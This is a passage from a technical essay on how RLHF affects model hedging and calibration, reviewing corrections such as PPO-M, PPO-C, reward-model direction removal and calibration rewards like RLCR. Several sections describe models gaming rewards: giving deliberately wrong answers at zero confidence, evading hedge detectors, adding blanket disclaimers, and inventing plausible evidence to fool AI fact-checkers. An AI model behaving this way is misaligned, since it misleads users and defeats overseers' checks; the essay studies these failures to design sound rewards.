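In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters judged prompts to be about 13 points less harmful on average, so their errors didn't cancel out. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtering would produce a better reward model.

They didn't measure hedging, and a consistency filter is unlikely to reduce the bias against it, because a rater who marks down every hedge is perfectly consistent. Removing raters who click at random would even make the measured bias slightly stronger, since random clicks dilute it.

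Letting raters answer "can't tell" might help more. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. If raters chose that option when they couldn't tell which answer was right, they would judge fewer comparisons by wording alone.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or repeated exposure to distressing material could push many raters' preferences in the same direction. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of the labels come from raters in such a state, whose preferences shift by 15 percentage points. This raises a 50% win rate to 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. With a β of 10, training would multiply the odds of the favoured style by about 3.3. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem if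 the same raters had labelled them.

Their paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit but has no results yet. The audit would count hedges, among other features, in answers from three stages of Tülu 3 8B: after fine-tuning on examples, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. This is close to the test needed to show whether preference training removes hedges. But three quarters of the 200 prompts concern distress or safety, and the plan doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o also supplied preference ratings for the DPO stage, so the audit would partly measure an AI judge's preferences.

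A more direct audit would show raters the same answer with and without a hedge, for questions with known answers. With 1,000 independent labels on right answers, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a 55 to 45 split would be easy to detect. But labels from the same person are not independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction for groups of raters who share working conditions, and it applies to repeated labels from one rater too. It divides the number of labels by

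1 + (n − 1) × ρ

where n is the number of labels in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If each rater labels 20 pairs and ρ is 0.1, then 1,000 labels are worth only about 345 independent ones, and the same split is less than two standard errors from even. It would therefore be better to hire more raters for the audit than to ask each one for more labels.

Developers can also audit labels they already have. Sharma and colleagues did this by estimating how features such as truthfulness and agreement affected raters' choices. Claude 2 suggested the features, and another audit could easily include "expresses doubt". But the estimates are less reliable when features overlap. Sharma and colleagues could not clearly separate the effect of agreeing with a user's explicit beliefs from that of agreeing with implied ones. "Sounds authoritative" and "contains no hedge" would probably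 overlap in the same way.

### Training with confidence scores

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections that use existing preference data and need no new labels. Both concern the 0-to-10 confidence score a model writes after its answer.

In their first method, PPO-M, developers retrain the reward model before tuning the policy. They start with an existing reward model and a set of comparisons in which the chosen answer is clearly better than the rejected one. They add a prompt that asks for a confidence score, then make two copies of each answer, one with a random high score and one with a random low score. The reward model learns from the loss

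−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

where r is the reward. The loss is small when the reward model favours high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Each term compares an answer with itself, so the answer's own quality cancels out. The loss therefore doesn't teach the model to rank chosen answers above rejected ones, which is why the method starts with a reward model that can already do so. After retraining, the reward model ranked ordinary pairs without scores about as well as before.

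Their second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. When a prompt asks for confidence, a program removes the score from the policy's output and the reward model scores only the answer. The program also keeps a running average of these rewards, in which each new batch has a weight of 0.1. The policy then receives

adjusted reward = r + w × (r − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

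where r is the reward for the answer alone, w is 2, and the confidence is on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows some invented examples with a running average of 1.

| Reward for the answer alone | Stated confidence | Adjustment | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 2 × 2 × 0.4 = +1.6 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 × 2 × (−0.3) = −1.2 | 1.8 |
| −0.5 | 0.9 | 2 × (−1.5) × 0.4 = −1.2 | −1.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 2 × (−1.5) × (−0.3) = +0.9 | 0.4 |

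High confidence therefore raises the reward for a good answer and lowers it for a bad one. But the formula never favours moderate confidence. When w is 2, a confidence of 0 earns the running average whatever the answer's quality, while a confidence of 1 doubles the answer's distance from that average. If answers to a kind of question usually score above average, a confidence of 1 earns the most, and if they usually score below it, 0 does. A model with a 70% chance of being right has no incentive to write 7 out of 10. Scoring rules that create this incentive can't be applied without knowing whether the answer was right.

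### How well these methods work

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, PPO-M lowered Llama 3 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) by 6.44 points. It also raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with PPO using the same confidence prompts and the original reward model. The corrected model was right 77% of the time, but its remaining calibration error implies an average confidence of about 96%.

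The next table compares ordinary PPO with both methods when Llama answers without step-by-step reasoning. Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better. AUROC measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Dataset | ECE: PPO | ECE: PPO-M | ECE: PPO-C | AUROC: PPO | AUROC: PPO-M | AUROC: PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| SciQ | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
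| CommonsenseQA | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Object counting | 0.508 | 0.479 | 0.441 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Both methods lowered ECE on every dataset, but their effect on AUROC was mixed. They seem mainly to have lowered the model's confidence overall, without making it much better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration error also remained very large where the model did badly. On GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning, the PPO-C model was right about 10% of the time, but its average confidence was about 91%.

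A version for DPO gave better results. Leng and colleagues added the two PPO-M terms to the DPO loss and trained a Mistral 7B model that had already gone through DPO. AUROC rose in all 12 comparisons, and ECE fell in 11. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data raised it to 0.60, so the confidence terms account for most of the gain.

These corrections had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, Llama scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

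### Good answers are not always correct

PPO-M treats the chosen answer as deserving confidence, although it may only be the better of two wrong answers. Suppose two answers to a hard question each have an independent 20% chance of being right. Both are wrong 64% of the time, and the reward model then learns to favour high confidence on a wrong answer. This would happen even if raters always recognised a right answer. On easy questions, where each answer has an 80% chance of being right, both are right 64% of the time, and the reward model then learns to favour low confidence on the rejected answer even though it is right. The method therefore rewards confidence according to how an answer compares with its competitor, which is least appropriate on hard questions, where readers most need a warning that the answer may be wrong.

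PPO-C has a similar problem, because an above-average reward can reflect good style. It also removes only the written score, so a phrase such as "I'm not sure" stays in the answer and can still lower its reward. Leng and colleagues measured written scores, so their results don't show whether either method makes models hedge more when nobody asks for their confidence.

PPO-C's running average is also a crude standard because it mixes rewards from different prompts. Preference training only determines the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can give high scores to every answer to one prompt and low scores to every answer to another. A poor answer to the first prompt could then count as above average. Wang, Shi and colleagues encountered this problem in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, while studying why reward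 models favour particular formats. They trained a small extra layer to predict the average reward for each prompt, then subtracted it from each answer's score. This might give PPO-C a fairer standard, but they studied format and length rather than confidence.

### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues developed a way to correct how a reward model scores hedged wording without retraining the model. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an activation, from which its last layer calculates the reward. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If hedging usually moves that point in a consistent direction, removing that direction from the activation should remove much of hedging's effect on the reward.

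To find the direction, the researchers took questions and answers and wrote each answer with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They averaged the activations for the hedged answers, subtracted the average for the plain ones, and scaled the difference to a length of one. Most benchmarks required only 500 questions for this. If h is an answer's activation and p is the hedging direction, the correction is

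new activation = h − α × (p · h) × p

where p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p, and α sets the strength of the correction. An α of 1 removes that component completely. For example, if h were (2, 5) and p were the first coordinate, the new activation would be (0, 5).

The table gives results before and after the correction, on questions that the researchers hadn't used to find the direction. The last two columns are simple averages over four benchmarks.

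| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong one | Wrong answer scores higher with a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 → 0.8 points | 46% → 72% | 5% → 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 → 1.8 points | 53% → 74% | 13% → 64% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 points | 28% → 60% | 5% → 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 22.6 → 0.5 points | 52% → 75% | 26% → 70% |
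| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 points | 40% → 49% | 34% → 46% |

The correction nearly eliminated the average penalty. It also made the scoring of hedges depend more on whether the reward model had ranked the answers correctly. Before the correction, the leading Skywork model scored a correct answer higher without a hedge about 98% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, and 94% when it hadn't. Afterwards, the figures were 65% and 39%. This is closer to the ideal, although a model that has ranked the answers correctly should score the unhedged version higher more than 65% of the time.

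General accuracy hardly changed on RewardBench 2. The four newer models' scores moved by at most 0.6 points, while DeBERTa's fell from 26.4% to 24.2%. Fein and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate answers from this benchmark on which the original and corrected models disagreed. The answers the corrected models chose expressed more uncertainty, so the effect extends beyond the stock phrase. The test didn't measure whether that uncertainty was justified.

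The correction can also change the scale of the rewards. For one Skywork model, the average gap between better and worse answers on RewardBench 2 fell from 20.2 to 5.2. If β stayed the same, this model's preferences would influence training only about a quarter as strongly. A developer might then credit the correction with an improvement that came partly from this weaker influence. Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy with the corrected rewards, so the correction's effect on a trained model's hedging is unknown.

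The method also depends on the bias having a simple direction. When the researchers tried it on agreement with the user, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. A stock hedge may be unusually easy to remove, while a sentence explaining why one date is doubtful could be harder to separate from the quality of the answer.

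### Corrections can overshoot

Efforts to correct length bias are a cautionary example. Older reward models often favoured long answers, so developers curated training data to remove that preference. Fein and colleagues tested the result with right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. The right solutions averaged 171 words, and the researchers also made longer versions averaging 477.

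DeBERTa scored the right solution higher than the wrong one 49.5% of the time when the right one was short and 83.7% when it was long. The newer AllenAI model had the opposite bias, with 81.2% when the right solution was short and 56.2% when it was long. Removing a length direction raised the 56.2% to 75.5%. The leading Skywork model improved only from 67.7% to 69.8%.

Removing a direction can also go too far. In their test of confidence labels, Fein and colleagues also removed the directions for the labels "low", "medium" and "high". For Skywork's Qwen 8B model, removal at full strength raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but an α of 1.5 reduced it almost to zero. For the leading Skywork model, full strength lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. The labels had carried useful information, which the correction removed along with the bias. Developers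 would need questions with known answers to choose the right strength for each model.

Policy training then amplifies whatever error remains. Suppose a developer adds a fixed bonus to hedged answers to cancel the penalty for hedging. If the bonus is 0.1 too large and β is 10, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of hedging by 2.7. To keep the change below a factor of 1.5, the developer would have to set the bonus within about 0.04 of the true reward gap, which is equivalent to measuring an almost even split to within one percentage point. An overcorrected model would add "I'm not sure" to answers it had no reason to doubt, which would make its hedges less informative.

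### The smallest penalty that works

Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF solution, measured by KL divergence, that shows an unwanted trait no more often than the starting model did. The correction they derive subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer with the trait.

The size of λ follows from the odds. Training multiplies the odds of the trait by m₁/m₀, the ratio of the average exponential weights, exp(β × reward), of answers with and without it. Subtracting λ from the reward multiplies m₁ by exp(−β × λ). The odds stay the same when exp(−β × λ) × m₁ equals m₀, so

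λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, the trait wouldn't grow even without a penalty, so λ is zero. The penalty lowers the total probability of answers with the trait, but it doesn't change the relative probabilities among those answers or among the answers without the trait. Training can therefore still favour the better answers within each group.

If every plain answer has the same reward advantage of 0.2, the right penalty λ on plain wording is 0.2 whatever β is. When rewards vary, the right penalty depends on β. In the earlier example, where one plain answer in ten contains a glaring error, the penalty is close to zero when β is very small, about 0.30 when β is 1, and 0.39 when β is 10. Developers who change the optimisation strength β would have to recalculate the penalty.

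Penalizing all plain, unhedged answers would only preserve the starting model's hedging habits. It is better to penalize only the plain answers that are wrong, so that training can still remove needless hedges from right answers. The table applies this to the earlier model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, with a β of 10 and a penalty of 0.2. The last column assumes a detector that correctly classifies 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong answers.

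| Out of 100 questions | Before training | Ordinary training | Penalty with a perfect detector | Penalty with an 80% detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and plain | 48 | 58 | 58 | 56 |
| Right and hedged | 12 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong and plain | 16 | 33 | 16 | 19 |
| Wrong and hedged | 24 | 7 | 24 | 21 |
| Share of plain answers that are right | 75% | 64% | 78% | 74% |

With a perfect detector, plain wording becomes a better sign of a right answer than it was before training. The 80% detector also undoes most of the damage. But a blanket penalty of 0.2 on all plain wording would restore the first column without checking any facts, and would leave 75% of plain answers right. The 80% detector's main advantage over the blanket penalty is that it leaves fewer needless hedges on right answers. Making hedging on wrong answers more common than it was at the start would require a penalty larger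 than this minimum.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test their correction in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. They say that calculating λ for every prompt would take too much computation at scale, and suggest a single penalty that holds the trait steady on average. For hedging, that average could hide a problem, because fewer unhedged errors about history might offset more unhedged errors about medicine.

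The detector is the most vulnerable part, because training rewards the policy for evading it. Suppose a model can give two plain wrong answers with equal rewards, and the detector catches only one. With a β of 10 and a penalty of 0.2, training multiplies the undetected error's probability relative to the detected one's by 7.4. A detector that was 80% accurate on the original model's answers could therefore become less accurate as training proceeds. Wen and colleagues' reading models became better at inventing plausible evidence during training, which could fool an AI fact-checker.

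The policy could also exploit the detector's definition of a hedge. A disclaimer at the end of every answer would avoid the penalty without telling the reader which claims to doubt. Developers would have to keep retesting the detector on the latest policy's answers, against fact-checks that are not part of the reward.

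## Can a model be rewarded for stating the right degree of confidence?

Developers can reward a model for stating the right degree of confidence if they can check its answers. In experiments, this has greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The gains are smaller on unfamiliar kinds of question, and the method is hardest to apply to the open-ended requests for which developers rely most on human preferences.

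### Scoring rules that reward honesty

The method depends on a proper scoring rule, which grades stated probabilities so that forecasters get their best average score by stating the true probability. Glenn Brier published one of the oldest, the Brier score, in a weather research journal in 1950. If a model states a confidence of q, its penalty is (1 − q)² when its answer is right and q² when it is wrong.

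Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The average penalty is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating p. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6, 0.28 for stating 0.8, and 0.40 for stating 1.0. A reward for correctness alone averages 0.6 in all three cases, so it gives the model no reason to prefer 0.6 to 1.0.

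The penalty must use the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If it used the plain distance, a model that is right 60% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1.0, so it would do best by claiming certainty. PPO-C, which adjusts the reward in proportion to confidence, rewards extreme values for the same reason.

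The logarithmic score is also proper. It gives a reward of ln(q) for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and it penalizes false certainty much more heavily. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.92 at 60% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, compared with 0.36 and 0.98 under the Brier score.

### Paying for correctness and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty, and writes a confidence between 0 and 1. It then receives

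reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states its true chance of being right earns p − p(1 − p) on average, which equals p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough information. The table also gives averages over six datasets that the model hadn't trained on, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

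| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
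| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration reward cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. The model trained only for correctness is a weak baseline because it wasn't trained to state a confidence. Its scores match those of a model that answers 63% of questions correctly and always states 100% confidence. The separate confidence model, a stronger baseline, came close to RLCR on HotpotQA but was clearly worse at separating right from wrong answers on the other datasets.

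An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The RLCR model sometimes gave several incompatible answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%. In a second run, on 15,000 mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When the researchers prompted the model rewarded only for correctness to write such an analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was still low, at 0.09, when they told it to skip the analysis.

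*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score and protects accuracy in a different way. The model answers a trivia question and then gives a confidence score from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence score. Llama 3 8B Instruct's ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02, its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, and its accuracy stayed at 63%. In the same comparison, PPO-M and PPO-C had ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36, about the same as the untrained model.

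Transfer to other subjects was again weaker. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On common-sense questions, it hardly changed (0.28 to 0.29), although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

### How a model can game the reward

Fixing the answer first stops a model from exploiting the scoring rule. If the reward depends only on the Brier score, a model can deliberately give a wrong answer, state zero confidence, and receive no penalty. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of success would receive an average penalty of 0.24.

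Adding a reward for correctness helps only if it is large enough relative to the calibration penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out when a reward is safe. They write f(c) for the reward when the answer is right and the stated confidence is c, and g(c) for the reward when it is wrong. A safe reward has to meet three conditions:

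- Higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- Stating the true probability gives the highest average reward.
- The average reward for an honest statement rises with the probability of being right.

They prove that these conditions reduce to two checks. First, when the model slightly raises its stated confidence, c, the ratio of its gain if right to its loss if wrong must be (1 − c) to c. At a confidence of 0.6, for example, the loss must be 1.5 times the gain. Second, as confidence approaches zero, the reward for a right answer must be at least as large as the reward for a wrong one.

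The second check matters because an honest model's average reward rises with p, its chance of being right, at the rate f(p) − g(p). If a wrong answer is rewarded more than a right one at low confidence, that average falls as p rises over that range. The table applies this to several rewards.

| Reward | Average for an honest answer | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | Yes, but it ignores confidence |
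| Brier score only | −p(1 − p) | No |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | p² | Yes |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | p(2p − 1) | No: negative when p is below 0.5 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | p + p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | No: negative when p is below about 0.65 |

A wrong answer with no confidence earns zero under all of these rewards. So when an honest answer earns less than zero on average, the model does better by giving a wrong answer with no confidence.

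Tan and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct. When they rewarded only calibration, accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset. When the reward counted the Brier score twice, the model gave up on only some questions. Compared with training for correctness alone, accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 42% to 23% on medium ones, and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Some models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The same reward drove accuracy to zero on one set of mathematics problems but made almost no difference on another, so models don't always learn to exploit a loophole in the reward.

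Accuracy under the safe rewards was mostly close to accuracy under correctness-only training. One exception was a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, which lowered accuracy on the easier problems in one mathematics set from 53% to 33%. A reward that passes the checks evidently removes the incentive to fail, but training with it can still go badly.

This theory also connects calibration rewards with Kalai and colleagues' proposal to change how benchmarks score guesses. Under their proposal, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. When t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. Suppose a model takes this test at every threshold t and answers whenever its stated confidence c is above t. If each score is weighted by 2(1 − t), the scores add up to 1 −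 (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is exactly the RLCR reward. A single confidence score can therefore serve users who need different levels of certainty before they act.

### Models rarely try low confidence

Even with a safe reward, a model can only learn from confidence scores that it writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 5% of answers sampled from three recent open models had a confidence below 0.5. The scores clustered at a few high values, even for wrong answers.

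Wang and colleagues prove that the training pressure on each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already uses it. If a model almost always writes 95%, a better value such as 40% gets little reinforcement because it rarely appears. When they applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve during training. The model had mostly switched between a few confidence values that it used often. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

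Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model writes 50 answers to each question. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's correctness (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target still equals the success rate of 0.6. The researchers then balance the examples so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones.

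Starting from this stage improved ECE and AUROC for all five training methods they tested. With RLCR, average ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, while accuracy rose by nearly two points on both. But fine-tuning without reinforcement learning lowered AUROC on the other subjects from 0.66 to 0.61.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) instead has the model give two scores, one for its reasoning and one for its answer, and adds a penalty to the RLCR reward. When the answer is right, the penalty grows with the squared difference between the two scores. When the answer is wrong, it grows with the square of the reasoning score. Compared with RLCR on unfamiliar subjects, this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.20 to 0.16 and raised its accuracy by about a point, but its AUROC stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing. Qwen3-8B's ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.17,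 and its AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

The improvement in ECE may come partly from a general push towards lower confidence. If both penalties have a weight of λ and the model knows only its chance p of being right, the answer score that earns the most reward is p / (1 + λp(1 − p)), which is below p. With a λ of 0.5 and a 60% chance of being right, the model earns the most by stating about 54%. Lower scores help a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but the reward no longer favours stating its actual chance of being right.

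### From scores to ordinary prose

A single confidence score doesn't show how likely the alternatives are. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR so that a model gives several answers, each with its own confidence. In one medical example, the model lists tuberculosis at 40%, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. On a diagnosis dataset, the lists covered more of the plausible conditions than separate answers from a model trained with ordinary RLCR, but the first diagnosis was right less often (43% compared with 55%).

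Most answers, however, are paragraphs that make many claims without confidence scores. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) judge such text by its effect on a reader, who reads a paragraph and then estimates the probabilities of possible answers to a related question. The text is linguistically calibrated if those estimates are well calibrated.

"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" describes training Llama 2 7B in two steps. First, Llama wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model combined them into one, wording each claim according to how often it appeared. Fine-tuning on these summaries taught Llama to write phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". Second, a simulated reader used Llama's paragraph to answer a trivia question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct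 answer.

This reward doesn't have the loophole that Tan and colleagues describe. It depends on the probability the reader gives the correct answer, not on the model's forecast of its own success, so a deliberately wrong or empty paragraph earns less. If the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 60%, the reward is −0.5. If an uninformative paragraph leaves the reader giving ten possible answers equal probability, the reward is −2.3.

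Human readers made better-calibrated forecasts from this model's text than from that of a version trained for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. The benefit carried over to biographies, which were not part of the training. In a biography of a Formula 1 engineer, the model gives 75% confidence to one claim about his employers and 50% to another, and expresses uncertainty about where he was born, while the version trained for accuracy states his whole career as fact. Some of the improvement in accuracy on biographies came from vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

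Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, also use a simulated listener, but they train with DPO. A model wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model decided whether to accept each one, with the answer itself blanked out so that it had to judge the wording. The researchers then ranked the outcomes from best to worst:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
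2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

In a test on 100 questions, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model, and they did not reject significantly more right ones. The model hedged more when it was unsure, sounded more authoritative when it was right, and said "I don't know" more often. DPO can therefore teach a model to hedge appropriately if the comparisons favour hedging. This suggests that the main obstacle is biased labels rather than the algorithm.

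LACIE ranks a rejected wrong answer as highly as an accepted right one, so a model could do well by being wrong and sounding doubtful. Training on a fixed set of honest attempts probably limits this risk, but repeated rounds of training on the model's own new answers could increase it.

### Do hedging words have a stable meaning?

Rewarding accurate confidence scores won't necessarily improve a model's wording. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use hedging phrases consistently, even if the phrases reflect different levels of confidence than when people use them. They asked 13 models questions from 11 datasets and told them to use at most one hedge per sentence. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers and counted how many did not contradict it. They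 then calculated the average confidence for each phrase.

Within a dataset, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16. When the researchers applied averages from one dataset to another, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. So a phrase such as "I think" can go with quite different levels of confidence in different subjects.

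Most models seemed to rank the phrases consistently across subjects, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these models, whether a sentence is hedged is a more dependable signal than which phrase it uses.

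This test compares a model's wording with how consistent its answers are, not with whether they are correct. Preference training can make a model repeat the same wrong answer, so its wording could match its internal confidence and still mislead the reader. Liu and Cohan did not compare models before and after preference training, and they list the effect of different training methods as an open question.

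Training can also directly reward confidence stated in words by assigning each word a value. Wang and colleagues tried this with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". CalibSFT again helped, but calibration on mathematics was better with percentages, which allow finer distinctions.

### When nobody can check the answer

All these training methods require a way to tell which answers are right. The experiments used trivia, mathematics and other questions with answer keys. Developers use human preferences mainly for requests that have no answer key, such as advice, summaries and explanations.

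Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a language model or a reward model trained on human preferences could judge correctness instead. But a scoring rule then rewards the model being trained for predicting the judge's verdict. Suppose that model is right 60% of the time, and the judge approves every right answer and half of the wrong ones. The judge approves 80% of answers, so the model scores highest by stating 80% confidence, which is 20 points too high. If the judge approves more wrong answers when they are worded assertively, training also rewards the model for writing more assertively.

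Developers could also train a model on questions with known answers and hope that it states the right degree of confidence on other questions too. The results on biographies are encouraging, but Band and colleagues could only measure that success by checking the claims against Wikipedia. For advice or interpretation, it may not even be clear what being right 70% of the time would mean.

### Would later preference training undo the gain?

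The order of training could matter, because the main experiments described here all applied the calibration reward last. Bani-Harouni and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, so the reward can correct overconfidence from earlier training. Their experiment doesn't show that the correction would persist after another round of RLHF.

In theory, preference training might not reward a model for stating the right degree of confidence. Suppose that on questions a model gets right 60% of the time, it writes "60%" in nine answers out of ten and "90%" in the other. If a reward model scores "90%" 0.2 points higher, training to the optimum with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1 multiplies the odds of "90%" by about 7.4. This raises its share of answers from 10% to 45% and the model's average stated confidence from 63% to 73.5%. A more consistent model would change less. If it wrote "90%"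 only once in a thousand answers, the same training would raise that share to less than 1%.

Preference training may have little effect on a model's confidence scores, because ordinary preference data rarely contains them. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary PPO raised Llama's stated confidence only slightly, but that confidence had little room to rise. Preference training is more likely to affect hedges in prose, because they appear in the answers that raters compare. Developers could reduce the risk of losing calibration by applying the calibration reward last, or by using it alongside the preference reward with enough weight to offset the penalty for hedging.
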